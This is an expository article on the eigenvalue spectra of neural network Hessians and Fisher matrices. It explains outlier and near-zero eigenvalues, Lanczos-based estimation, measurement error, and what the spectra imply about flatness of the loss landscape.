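# Outlier and near-zero eigenvalues in neural network Hessians, and whether they show a flat loss landscape

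## What do the Hessian and the Fisher matrix say about a network?

A neural network uses a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each setting of the weights is a place and the loss is its height. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and it describes how the landscape curves around one place. The Fisher matrix has the same size and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the weights change slightly. In a trained network, both matrices usually have large values in a few directions and values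 close to zero in a great many others. Whether this makes the landscape flat in nearly every direction depends on the definition of "flat".

### Curvature, direction by direction

Write θ for the list of p weights and L(θ) for the loss, averaged over the training examples. The gradient g is the list of the p first derivatives of the loss, that is, its slope along each weight. For a small step δ away from θ, Taylor's theorem gives the second-order expansion

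L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the slope along weight j changes as weight k moves. For a smooth loss, the error of the formula shrinks with the cube of the step's length. The formula is therefore good close to θ, but nothing in it fixes how close.

Because H is symmetric, it has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another. An eigenvector is a direction v that the matrix only rescales, so that Hv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. At a point where the gradient is zero, moving a distance t along an eigenvector of length 1 changes the loss by about ½λt². The loss therefore curves upwards along an eigenvector if its eigenvalue is positive and downwards if it is negative. For a step that combines several eigenvectors, these contributions add up. The full set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. In *Explaining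 Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) trained a modest image classifier with 410,880 weights, so its Hessian has 410,880 eigenvalues and about 169 billion entries.

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact spectra for small networks and found a few large outliers separated from a bulk of eigenvalues around zero. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, lists reports of similar patterns across many architectures and datasets, and in several matrices related to the Hessian. Few people dispute the pattern, but its cause and implications are disputed. The 2016 paper held that a degenerate Hessian, one with zero eigenvalues, implies locally flat regions. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized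 Neural Networks*, went further and argued that it may be misleading to speak of separate narrow and wide basins, since surplus weights can create large connected regions at the bottom of the landscape. These conclusions are hard to establish because a Hessian describes the loss at only one point, and most of the eigenvalues in the bulk may be small without being zero.

### Two sources of curvature

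The loss depends on the weights through the network's outputs. Curvature can therefore come from the loss function, which bends as the outputs move, or from the outputs, which bend as the weights move. To separate the two, take one training example with a single output f and loss ℓ(f). By the chain rule, the slope along weight j is ℓ′(f) · ∂f/∂θⱼ. Differentiating once more, with the product rule, gives

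∂²ℓ/∂θⱼ∂θₖ = ℓ″(f) · ∂f/∂θⱼ · ∂f/∂θₖ + ℓ′(f) · ∂²f/∂θⱼ∂θₖ

With several outputs the algebra is the same. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Let A be the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs, and let r_c be the first derivative of ℓ with respect to output c. Averaging over the training examples gives

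H = G + R, where G = average of JᵀAJ and R = average of Σ_c r_c ∇²f_c

G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and R is the residual term. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) calls G the "outer-product Hessian" and R the "functional Hessian".

The Gauss-Newton matrix G is the easier one to interpret. For a direction v, Jv is the first-order change in the outputs, and vᵀGv is the average of (Jv)ᵀA(Jv). This average is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are. For squared error, it is zero only when no output on the training examples changes to first order. Martens (2014) points out in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that G is exactly the Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation at θ. G therefore contains no information about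 the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters.

R contains that information, weighted by the remaining error. For the squared error ½(f − y)², the weight r is f − y, so R vanishes when the network fits every example exactly. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between H and G using the total size of the errors and the largest curvature of any output. A zero gradient does not guarantee that R vanishes, because the errors on individual examples can cancel in the average without being zero. Sagun and colleagues drop R near a minimum by also assuming, perhaps reasonably, that the errors are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs.

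The residual term R can be non-zero even when a network is linear or piecewise linear. Singh and colleagues derive a non-zero R for networks with no nonlinearity, where it arises because the weights of different layers multiply one another. In networks with the common ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z), software can also miss curvature because the unit's slope jumps at z = 0. Arjevani gives the example of averaging max(0, X − w) over a standard normal X. For almost every draw of X, the second derivative in w is zero, and automatic differentiation returns zero. But the average is a smooth function of w, with a second derivative of about 0.4 at w = 0. A Hessian that software computes example by example can therefore miss curvature of the expected loss.

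### The Fisher matrix

Suppose the network assigns a probability p(y | x, θ) to each label y for the input x, and let s be the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to the weights. The Fisher matrix is

F = average over inputs of E(ssᵀ)

where E stands for the average over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The true labels play no part.

This matrix measures local change in the predictions. The standard yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions agree. From the prediction at θ to the one at θ + δ, it is the average of log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y | x, θ + δ), with y drawn from the prediction at θ. Expand the second logarithm in δ. The constant terms cancel. The first-order term contains E(s), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so their sum has no slope. What remains is −½ δᵀE(∇² log p)δ. Now ∇² log p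 equals (∇²p)/p − ssᵀ, and the average of (∇²p)/p is the second derivative of the total probability, which is zero again. Hence, averaged over inputs,

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F thus determines the second-order term for a change in predictions, as H does for a change in loss, but the expansion for predictions never has a first-order term.

The two matrices are also related through the network's outputs. By the chain rule, s = Jᵀu, where u is the gradient of log p with respect to the outputs, so F is an average of JᵀBJ with B = E(uuᵀ). The argument just given for the weights also applies to the outputs, so B is the average second derivative of −log p with respect to them. If the loss is −log p, A is the same second derivative, taken at the true label. A and B are then equal if this second derivative does not depend on the label. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*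 (2025) states that this condition holds for both common losses.

In classification the outputs are usually scores f₁, f₂ and so on, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss for the true label c is then

−log p_c = −f_c + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The label enters the loss only through −f_c, which is linear, so its second derivative is zero. The rest of the loss gives A = B = diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is the list of predicted probabilities, and so F = G. Squared error corresponds to treating the output as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance σ². Then −log p is (y − f)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its second derivative with respect to f is 1/σ² for every y. This gives F = G/σ², so the two matrices are equal when σ = 1.

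When a network fits its data closely and R is small, H, G and F are nearly equal, so finding outliers and a near-zero bulk in the Fisher matrix adds little evidence beyond finding them in the Hessian. With a two-class softmax, the entries of A have size π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when the network gives each class a probability of 50% and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%. High confidence alone can therefore push all the eigenvalues of G and F towards zero, even when the scores fed into the softmax still change readily with the weights.

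Many papers compute a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher", which uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model. Kunstner and colleagues show that for squared error, it is the sum of each example's JᵀJ multiplied by that example's squared error. It therefore shrinks toward zero as the fit improves, while the true Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian. Some studies of curvature have used the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian, and near-zero eigenvalues found that way may reflect only a good fit.

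### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has two weights, a and b, and no nonlinearity. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b. With a single training example, input 1 and target 1, the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

*Product-Stability* (2026) studies this family with a general loss of the product instead of squared error. With squared error, the gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a), and the Hessian has rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²). At the point (1, 1), the loss and gradient are zero and both rows of the Hessian are (1, 1). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The loss therefore curves steeply in one direction and has no curvature in the other, which is a small-scale version of the pattern in large networks.

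The zero eigenvalue arises because the minima form a curve. The loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when ab = 1, so the minima lie on a hyperbola that passes through (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼). At (1, 1) the curve runs in the direction (1, −1), which is the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. The network computes the same function everywhere on the curve, since its output for any input x is abx = x.

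In this example J = (b, a), so G has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and R has rows (0, ab − 1) and (ab − 1, 0). On the curve ab = 1, R is zero and H = G = F, taking σ = 1. The empirical Fisher is zero in every entry there, so it does not show the steep direction. Off the curve, H and G differ. At (2, 1) the error is 1, and G has eigenvalues 5 and 0, while H has eigenvalues of about 5.85 and −0.85.

### Three meanings of "flat"

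"Flat" may mean that the second derivative of the loss along some direction is zero at one point, or that the loss stays constant over a finite distance, along a straight line or a curved path. It may also mean that the network's predictions stay unchanged, but that claim is definite only once the inputs are specified. All of these hold on the curve ab = 1, which makes them easy to confuse, but a small change to the example can make some hold without the others.

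A straight line from (1, 1) along the zero eigenvector leads to (1 + s, 1 − s), where the product is 1 − s² and the loss is ½s⁴, or t⁴/8 at distance t. The curvature at the start is zero, but the loss reaches 0.125 at distance 1 and 2 at distance 2. Staying at zero loss requires following the curve of zero-loss points. Other landscapes have no such curve. For example, the function w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0 but rises on both sides. Arjevani therefore uses the term "flat vectors" only for directions tangent to a path of constant loss, not for every direction in the null space (the set of directions with eigenvalue exactly zero).

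Conversely, the loss can stay constant along a curve even where its second derivative along the curve's tangent is not zero. Everywhere on the curve ab = 2, the loss is ½ and every prediction is the same as at (2, 1), but the second derivative of the loss along the tangent at (2, 1) is −0.8. Kühn and Rosenow state the general rule that when the weights can change continuously without changing the network's function, the Gauss-Newton matrix has a zero eigenvalue everywhere, but the Hessian is guaranteed one only where the gradient is zero.

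A network's predictions can change while its loss stays constant. For example, errors of 3 and 4 on two examples give the same total squared error as errors of 5 and 0. At zero squared error, any change in the training predictions raises the loss, but predictions on other inputs can still change without affecting it. If a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained only on inputs with x₂ = 0, changing w₂ does not affect the loss or any training prediction, but it changes the output for every input in which x₂ is not zero. If the training predictions stay the same, the training loss does too, provided that the loss contains no separate penalty on the weights.

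These examples all have eigenvalues of exactly zero, whereas measured bulks lie mostly near zero, and what counts as near depends on the scale. Arjevani notes that changing how lengths are measured among the weights changes the non-zero eigenvalues but not the null space. Small eigenvalues can also add up. Suppose 400,000 directions each have eigenvalue 0.0001. A step of length 1 along one of them raises the loss by 0.00005. A step with a component of length 1 along each of them raises it by 20, if the second-order expansion still holds that far out.

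## What do measured Hessian spectra look like?

Researchers can compute exact spectra only for small networks, because the number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights. For a language model with 120 billion weights, the Hessian has more than 10²² entries. For larger networks, researchers multiply the Hessian by a limited number of vectors and estimate the spectrum from the results. The estimate is accurate for the outliers but blurs the eigenvalues near zero, which matter most for flatness.

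### Multiplying by a matrix without storing it

Training software already computes the gradient g of the loss. For a fixed vector v, gᵀv is the slope of the loss along v. Differentiating gᵀv with respect to weight j gives the sum over k of H_jk v_k, so its gradient is Hv, the product of the Hessian and v. Barak Pearlmutter published this method in 1994. It gives Hv without forming the Hessian and takes only a few times as much computation as the gradient.

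For the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² and v = (1, 0), gᵀv is (ab − 1)b. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are both 1 at the point (1, 1), and they form the first column of the Hessian. Repeating this for every weight gives the whole matrix, but it takes p products, so it is practical only when p is at most a few thousand.

A cruder method needs only ordinary gradients. It moves the weights a short distance ε along v and then the same distance the other way, and divides the difference between the two gradients by 2ε:

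Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

This suits very large models, whose weights lie spread across many processors, but the answer depends on the choice of ε.

### From products to a spectrum

The Lanczos algorithm, which Cornelius Lanczos published in 1950, turns a series of such products into a small matrix that resembles the large one.

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1. Call it q₁.
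2. At step j, compute Hqⱼ and record αⱼ = qⱼᵀHqⱼ. Subtract from Hqⱼ its components along q₁ to qⱼ. Record the length of the remainder as βⱼ, and divide the remainder by βⱼ to get the next vector, qⱼ₊₁.
3. After m steps, build an m × m matrix T with the α values on its diagonal, the β values directly beside the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T, which is easy because m is small.

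The eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values, are the estimates. The weight of each is the square of the first entry of its eigenvector, and the weights add up to 1.

The weights depend on the random starting vector q₁. Its squared component along any one eigenvector of H is 1/p on average, so q₁ samples all p eigenvalues evenly. The Ritz values and their weights compress this sample into m points, preserving the average of each power of the eigenvalues up to 2m − 1. Researchers often average over several random starts and replace each point with a narrow bell curve to produce a smooth density. This procedure is called stochastic Lanczos quadrature.

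The compression can lose individual eigenvalues, as the two-weight Hessian at (1, 1) shows. Both of its rows are (1, 1). Starting from q₁ = (1, 0), the first step gives Hq₁ = (1, 1), α₁ = 1, a remainder of (0, 1) and β₁ = 1. Stopping there leaves a single Ritz value of 1 with weight 1, which is the mean of the true eigenvalues, 2 and 0. A second step gives α₂ = 1, and T then has the correct eigenvalues, each with weight ½. In a large network there are never enough steps to separate all the eigenvalues, so a Ritz value near zero usually represents a huge group of them.

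The algorithm finds isolated extreme eigenvalues first. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that ten steps reliably recovered all nine outliers of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where the largest eigenvalue was about 62,000 times the size of the bulk. Small eigenvalues take far more steps. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so ten steps reach about 1/100, 90 steps about 1/8,000 and 1,200 steps about 1/1,400,000. A Hessian with large eigenvalues of both signs is harder, because the algorithm has to find the eigenvalues at both ends before it resolves those in the middle, which roughly halves the effective number of steps.

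### Exact spectra of small networks

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun avoided these problems by keeping their networks tiny. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using every image for each gradient step. With two hidden units the Hessian has 1,600 eigenvalues, and with ten it has 7,960. After training, most eigenvalues lay at or near zero, and they became more concentrated there as hidden units were added. Replacing the digits with random patterns changed the spectrum both before and after training.

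Their second experiment used points in a plane, drawn from two Gaussian clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). After training, networks with 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 weights all had two eigenvalues isolated from the rest. The additional eigenvalues of the larger networks were at or near zero. The pattern also appeared with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Widening the clusters until they overlapped increased the top two eigenvalues by much more than they normally varied across 5,000 random initialisations. Arjevani trained a similar network on the same two clusters with a different optimiser and found the same pattern.

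Sagun and colleagues tested network size more directly in a 2017 follow-up. They trained four networks, with hidden layers of 10, 30, 50 and 70 units, on the same 1,000 MNIST images, using the same step size and number of steps. The 120 largest eigenvalues traced nearly the same curve in all four networks, and the additional eigenvalues in the larger networks were all small. Some of the small eigenvalues were negative, even long after training had stopped making useful progress. These negative eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the outliers, and their share of the spectrum stayed about the same as the network grew.

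In these experiments, surplus weights add low-curvature directions without changing the steep ones. However, the experiments used only one small dataset and simple networks, and the number of outliers depends partly on how they are separated from the bulk. In one of the 2017 runs, with 20 clusters of data, cutting the spectrum at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues gave 4 outliers, while cutting it at the largest ratio gave 21.

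### Image networks with millions of weights

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, applied stochastic Lanczos quadrature to networks of practical size. They first checked it on an MNIST network with 15,910 weights, small enough to compute every eigenvalue. With 90 steps, ten random starts and bell curves with a standard deviation of about 0.003, the area between the estimated and exact smoothed curves was 0.0012, where each curve encloses an area of 1. In that network the bulk ran from about −0.2 to 0.4 and the outliers from 0.4 to 10. An eigenvalue of 0.4 is small only compared with the outliers, since to second order a step of length 1 along its eigenvector raises the loss by 0.2.

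They then tracked the spectrum while training larger networks, including ResNet-32, an image classifier with 460,000 weights trained on CIFAR-10. Large negative eigenvalues dominated ResNet-32's spectrum at random initialization but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of training. The spectrum then kept its overall shape, with more than 99.99% of eigenvalues close to zero and at most about 46 elsewhere.

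The negative part of the spectrum was larger relative to the positive part on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. At the end of training a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues summed to 0.434 on the paper's scale, against 0.449 for the positive ones. The sums of squares were 0.025 for the negative eigenvalues and 0.036 for the positive ones, compared with 0.025 and 0.179 on CIFAR-10. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the negative eigenvalues in earlier studies were tiny because the datasets were small, and a network can fit a small dataset almost perfectly. Negative curvature can only come from the residual term here, because the loss is convex in the outputs. Sagun and colleagues had taken the small negative eigenvalues on MNIST as a sign that this term hardly matters, but that inference fails on ImageNet.

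The outliers also depended on the architecture. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values according to their mean and spread over the current batch of examples. Large outliers appeared far from the bulk in networks without it, but stayed much closer when it was used. This difference has been proposed as an explanation for why networks with batch normalisation train faster. Lowering the learning rate late in training made the large eigenvalues shrink, although many researchers expected smaller steps to lead into sharper minima. Removing the shortcut connections that define a ResNet also moved the eigenvalues towards zero, although earlier plots of the loss had suggested that the shortcuts smooth the landscape.

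In a fully trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the total absolute value of all the eigenvalues. Each is tiny, but together they contribute about as much curvature as the outliers. The near-zero eigenvalues are unlikely to be caused only by extremely confident predictions, which can shrink the Gauss-Newton matrix on their own, because the CIFAR-10 networks were trained on slightly softened labels that discourage predictions close to 100%.

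### Language models

The largest model with a published spectrum appears to be OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev (February 2026) measured its spectrum in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. They computed the loss on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 64 tokens (words or word fragments). They used finite differences with ε = 10⁻⁴ and ten Lanczos steps. To save memory, they did not keep all the Lanczos vectors or correct them for rounding errors. The estimated spectrum has extremely large negative eigenvalues.

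Such steep downward curvature is odd for a trained model. Granziol and Juarev take it as a sign that the model has not memorised this text. They call the plot only indicative because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, so training may never have minimised the loss they measured. The short sequences may also make the measured loss differ from the training loss.

Earlier measurements in *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) make that explanation plausible. Pythia-12B is a 12-billion-weight model trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Its Hessian had negative eigenvalues on small samples of the Pile, but they disappeared as the sample grew. On text from outside the training set, all the eigenvalues shrank with more data, but large negative ones remained. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, outliers appeared on real news articles but not on random data. A trained model's Hessian spectrum therefore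 depends on the text used to measure the loss.

Granziol also published the raw output of ten Lanczos steps on a 70-billion-parameter model, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. The table shows the run on a quarter of the WikiText data. The last column is each Ritz value's weight times 70 billion, which is roughly the number of eigenvalues that Ritz value represents.

| Ritz value | Weight | Eigenvalues represented |
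|---|---|---|
| −82,222 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 |
| −81,375 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.8 |
| −50,411 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3 |
| −36,873 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.4 |
| −22,338 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.2 |
| −7,015 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14 |
| 0.0145 | 1.0000 | 70 billion |
| 4,249 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26 |
| 11,932 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 |
| 21,408 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.6 |

Nine of the ten values together represent about 50 directions, and the central one represents all the others. By the rule of thumb for a spectrum with two large ends, ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/25 of the largest, or about 3,300 here. That fits the table, where the values nearest the central one are −7,015 and 4,249. An eigenvalue of 100 would probably not have been separated from the central group, although to second order a step of length 1 along its eigenvector would raise the loss by 50. A plot of these ten points shows a tall spike at zero, which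 would look much the same whether the 70 billion eigenvalues were exactly zero or spread over several orders of magnitude.

The table also shows that the second-order expansion can fail within a very short step. For an eigenvalue of −82,222, it predicts that a step of length t along the eigenvector, in the more favourable direction, lowers the loss by at least 41,111t². A language model's loss cannot fall below zero, so if it starts at 3, the expansion must fail before t reaches 0.009.

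Meterez and colleagues used a much smaller model and examined eigenvalues much further down the spectrum. They trained a language model with about 150 million weights, or 168 million including its input and output tables, on 3 billion tokens of web text, and then ran 1,200 Lanczos steps. The spectrum often split into a "head", with roughly as many eigenvalues as the vocabulary had tokens (8,192), and a long tail. In the tail, eigenvalues fell with their rank i roughly as i^(−0.96) for the Gauss-Newton matrix and i^(−0.65) for the Hessian. From rank 100,000 to rank 10 million, these exponents imply a fall by a factor of about 80 for the first and 20 for the second. The tail had the same shape for every batch size (the number of sequences in each training step), and the spectrum hardly changed in the second half of training.

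A steady decline like this has no obvious point in the tail that separates small eigenvalues from zero, unlike a spectrum with a few large eigenvalues and a lump at zero. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, also report a power law in both image networks and language models, and present it as structure that the two-part description missed. When the exponent is near 1, each tenfold range of ranks adds about the same amount to the sum of the eigenvalues, so ranks from one million to ten million together contribute about as much to the sum as ranks from 10,000 to 100,000. However, Meterez and colleagues compared the tails only up to about rank 10 million out of 168 million. The remaining eigenvalues, more than nine-tenths of the total, could continue the decline or drop to exactly zero.

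### What "near zero" can mean in a measurement

Some authors state a cut-off. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) sets a band around zero and excludes the eigenvalues inside it from its counts of both flat and downward-curving directions, because the Lanczos estimate cannot separate them from noise. The bell curves in the plots of Ghorbani and colleagues set a similar limit, since eigenvalues of 0 and 0.001 produce almost the same curve when its standard deviation is 0.003. These limits come from the method and would shrink with more Lanczos steps or narrower curves, but other sources of error are harder to remove.

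Computers round numbers, with a relative precision of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the common 32-bit format and about 0.004 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in AI. In the 70-billion-weight model, a second run on news articles gave a central Ritz value of 0.0000011 instead of 0.0145. Granziol noted that the smaller value was about ten times the 32-bit precision and left open whether it was really zero. But the standard error bound for the Lanczos algorithm, which the same paper quotes, grows with the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is about 80,000 here, so the bound allows an error of about 0.01. Rounding could therefore account for most of the 0.0145 and all of the 0.0000011. Granziol considers this worst-case bound too pessimistic, but neither value is good evidence for a small positive curvature or for an exact zero.

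Rounding also makes the Lanczos vectors gradually lose their right angles to one another, and the algorithm then finds the same large eigenvalue again and reports it as a new one. Granziol saw several of these duplicates, called ghosts, within 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-weight model and advises stopping before 20. The alternative is to store every Lanczos vector and correct each new one against the earlier ones. Meterez and colleagues did this because their runs otherwise lost accuracy after about 100 steps, whatever the number format. The stored vectors for a single checkpoint of their model filled about 750 gigabytes of memory, spread over 16 processors. At 120 billion weights, the same procedure would need several hundred times as much memory, which is why the largest models have the coarsest spectra.

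Finite-difference estimates also depend on the choice of ε. If ε is too small, subtracting two nearly equal gradients leaves mostly rounding error, and if it is too large, the result describes the average curvature over a stretch of the landscape instead of the curvature at a point. Granziol and Juarev tried several values on a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Outliers were clear when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² they disappeared, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

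A Hessian with tiny entries can still have large eigenvalues. In a sampled column of the Hessian of a 32-billion-weight model, Granziol found that 99.8% of the entries were smaller than 10⁻⁸, and took this as evidence that the matrix is sparse to within machine precision. But a matrix of that size with 10⁻⁸ in every position has an eigenvalue of about 330, the sum of the 33 billion entries in each row.

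Researchers usually compute the Hessian on part of the data, which adds sampling noise. For a network with p weights, if every entry had independent noise with standard deviation s, eigenvalues that are truly zero would spread out between −2s√p and 2s√p. With 10 billion weights and s = 10⁻⁸, that range is −0.002 to 0.002. Noise can therefore make zero curvature look slightly positive or negative, but the formula is only a rough guide because real sampling noise is not independent from entry to entry. Sampling also shifts the directions of the outliers. In *Hessian Surgery*, the nine outlier directions computed from 128 images lay at an average angle of 24 degrees to those computed from 512 images. With 256 images, the average angle was 14 degrees.

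The effect of sample size varies. The negative eigenvalues of Pythia-12B on the Pile disappeared with more data. But Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, even deep in the tail, and Granziol and Juarev found little change in the 160-million-weight Pythia after a thirtyfold increase in data.

For networks with ReLU units, automatic differentiation can give the wrong curvature even with unlimited data and exact arithmetic. In Arjevani's example, F(w) is the average of max(0, X − w) over a standard normal X, and automatic differentiation wrongly returns a second derivative of zero however many draws it uses. For a single draw, the slope in w is −1 when w is below X and 0 when w is above it. The slope changes only at w = X, and a draw equals w with probability zero.

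The slope of F itself is minus the probability that X exceeds w. Raising w by a small amount dw moves past the kinks of all draws between w and w + dw, and each of those slopes jumps from −1 to 0. The share of such draws is φ(w)dw, where φ is the Gaussian density. Hence

F″(w) = φ(w) = e^(−w²/2) / √(2π)

which is about 0.40 at w = 0 and 0.05 at w = 2.

With 1,000 fixed draws in place of the full distribution, the average is made up of short straight segments. Its second derivative is zero at almost every w, so the software's result is correct for that function. But the slope still rises from about −0.84 at w = −1 to −0.16 at w = 1, so the loss curves over visible distances even though the curvature is zero at nearly every point.

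Finite differences can detect this curvature if the step is wide enough. With ε = 0.1, about 80 of the 1,000 kinks lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the average slope changes by 0.08 over a distance of 0.2, which gives the correct value of 0.4. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the expected number of kinks in the interval is 0.08, so the estimate is usually zero. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun used ReLU units in their networks, so even the exact eigenvalues may omit part of the curvature of the expected loss.

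## Why are a few eigenvalues so large?

In classifiers, the number of outliers often roughly matches the number of classes. In 2017 Sagun and colleagues tested this by drawing points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters in a 100-dimensional space. They gave each cluster its own label and trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units. If the points in a cluster are similar, the gradients of the outputs at those points should be similar too. The gradients from k clusters should therefore point in about k main directions, and the Gauss-Newton matrix should have about k large eigenvalues.

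In the run that they plotted, the number of eigenvalues above the gap matched the number of classes exactly. Their full results are less tidy:

| Clusters | ReLU, full-batch training | ReLU, small batches | ReLU, small batches, wider clusters | Tanh, full-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| 20 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| 50 | 49 | 49 | 49 | not given |

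The ReLU columns show the number of eigenvalues above a bend in the ranked plot, which takes some judgement to locate. The paper gives no such cut-off for networks with tanh units (smooth S-shaped units), so the last column shows the number above the largest gap. The number of outliers clearly rises with the number of classes in the ReLU networks, though not always by one per added class, and hardly rises in the tanh networks.

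### Which part of the Hessian contains the outliers?

The outliers could come from either the Gauss-Newton matrix G or the residual term R. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) estimated the spectra of G, R and the full Hessian H for VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, trained on MNIST. The spectrum of G had outliers in about the same places as the spectrum of H, and the spectrum of R had none.

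On the training images, by contrast, most of the bulk came from R. Papyan found that R was never negligible compared with G, contrary to what Sagun and colleagues had assumed, and was sometimes larger. The second derivatives of the outputs are therefore needed to explain the bulk but not the outliers.

### How a shared gradient produces an outlier

G is an average of outer products, that is, of matrices of the form ggᵀ. Suppose the vectors g have mean μ and covariance S, where S describes how they scatter around the mean. Writing g as μ plus a deviation and multiplying out gives

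average of ggᵀ = μμᵀ + S

because the cross terms average to zero. The matrix μμᵀ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to the squared length of μ, and its eigenvector is μ itself.

This eigenvalue can be much larger than the others even when the individual vectors are noisy, because the mean lies along one direction while the scatter is spread over many. If each g has a squared length of 2 on average, half from the mean and half from scatter spread evenly over 1,000 directions, then the scatter adds an eigenvalue of only 0.001 in each of those directions, while the direction of the mean has an eigenvalue of about 1.

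If the vectors fall into C groups with different means, the group means contribute a matrix of rank at most C, which can produce up to C outliers. Two groups of equal size with means μ and −μ contribute μμᵀ, even though the overall mean is zero.

The vectors in G are built from gradients of the network's outputs. These gradients need not average to zero at a minimum of the loss, although the loss gradients do.

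### Class means and cross-class means

*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) traces the outliers to the means of the gradients. It points out that these means are not subtracted in G, although earlier work often described G as a covariance of gradients.

To see which means these are, take a classifier with C classes, a softmax and cross-entropy loss. The matrix A = diag(π) − ππᵀ can be rewritten as

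A = Σ_c′ π_c′ (e_c′ − π)(e_c′ − π)ᵀ

where e_c′ is a list with 1 in position c′ and 0 elsewhere. Since G is the average of JᵀAJ, it follows that

G = average of Σ_c′ π_c′ g_c′g_c′ᵀ, where g_c′ = Jᵀ(π − e_c′)

The vector g_c′ is the loss gradient the example would have if its label were c′. With ten classes, each image therefore contributes ten gradients, one for its true label and nine for the other labels, each weighted by the predicted probability of its label.

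Papyan sorts these vectors by the image's true class c and the candidate label c′, which gives 100 groups. After training, the vectors in the ten groups with c′ = c are close to zero, because the network already predicts those labels. The means of the other 90 groups cluster around ten class means, one for each true class. G then splits into three parts, which come from the class means, the spread of the 90 group means around them, and the spread of individual images within each group.

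Late in training, π is close to e_c, so g_c′ is close to ∇f_c − ∇f_c′, where ∇f_c is the gradient of the output for class c. All nine vectors from an image contain the same ∇f_c, so the vectors gather by true class. Early in training, the probabilities are nearly equal and g_c′ is roughly the average output gradient minus ∇f_c′, so the vectors should gather by candidate label. Papyan observed the switch from candidate label to true class on ImageNet, after about 10 passes through the training data for one network and 18 for another.

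Papyan compared eigenvalues calculated from the class means with measured outliers for three architectures, three image datasets and 20 training-set sizes. Each setting needed a search over 100 learning rates, for a total of 18,000 training runs. The C largest eigenvalues of G were usually close to those calculated from the class means alone. That calculation needs only a C × C table of dot products, so it avoids searching for eigenvalues in a space with millions of dimensions.

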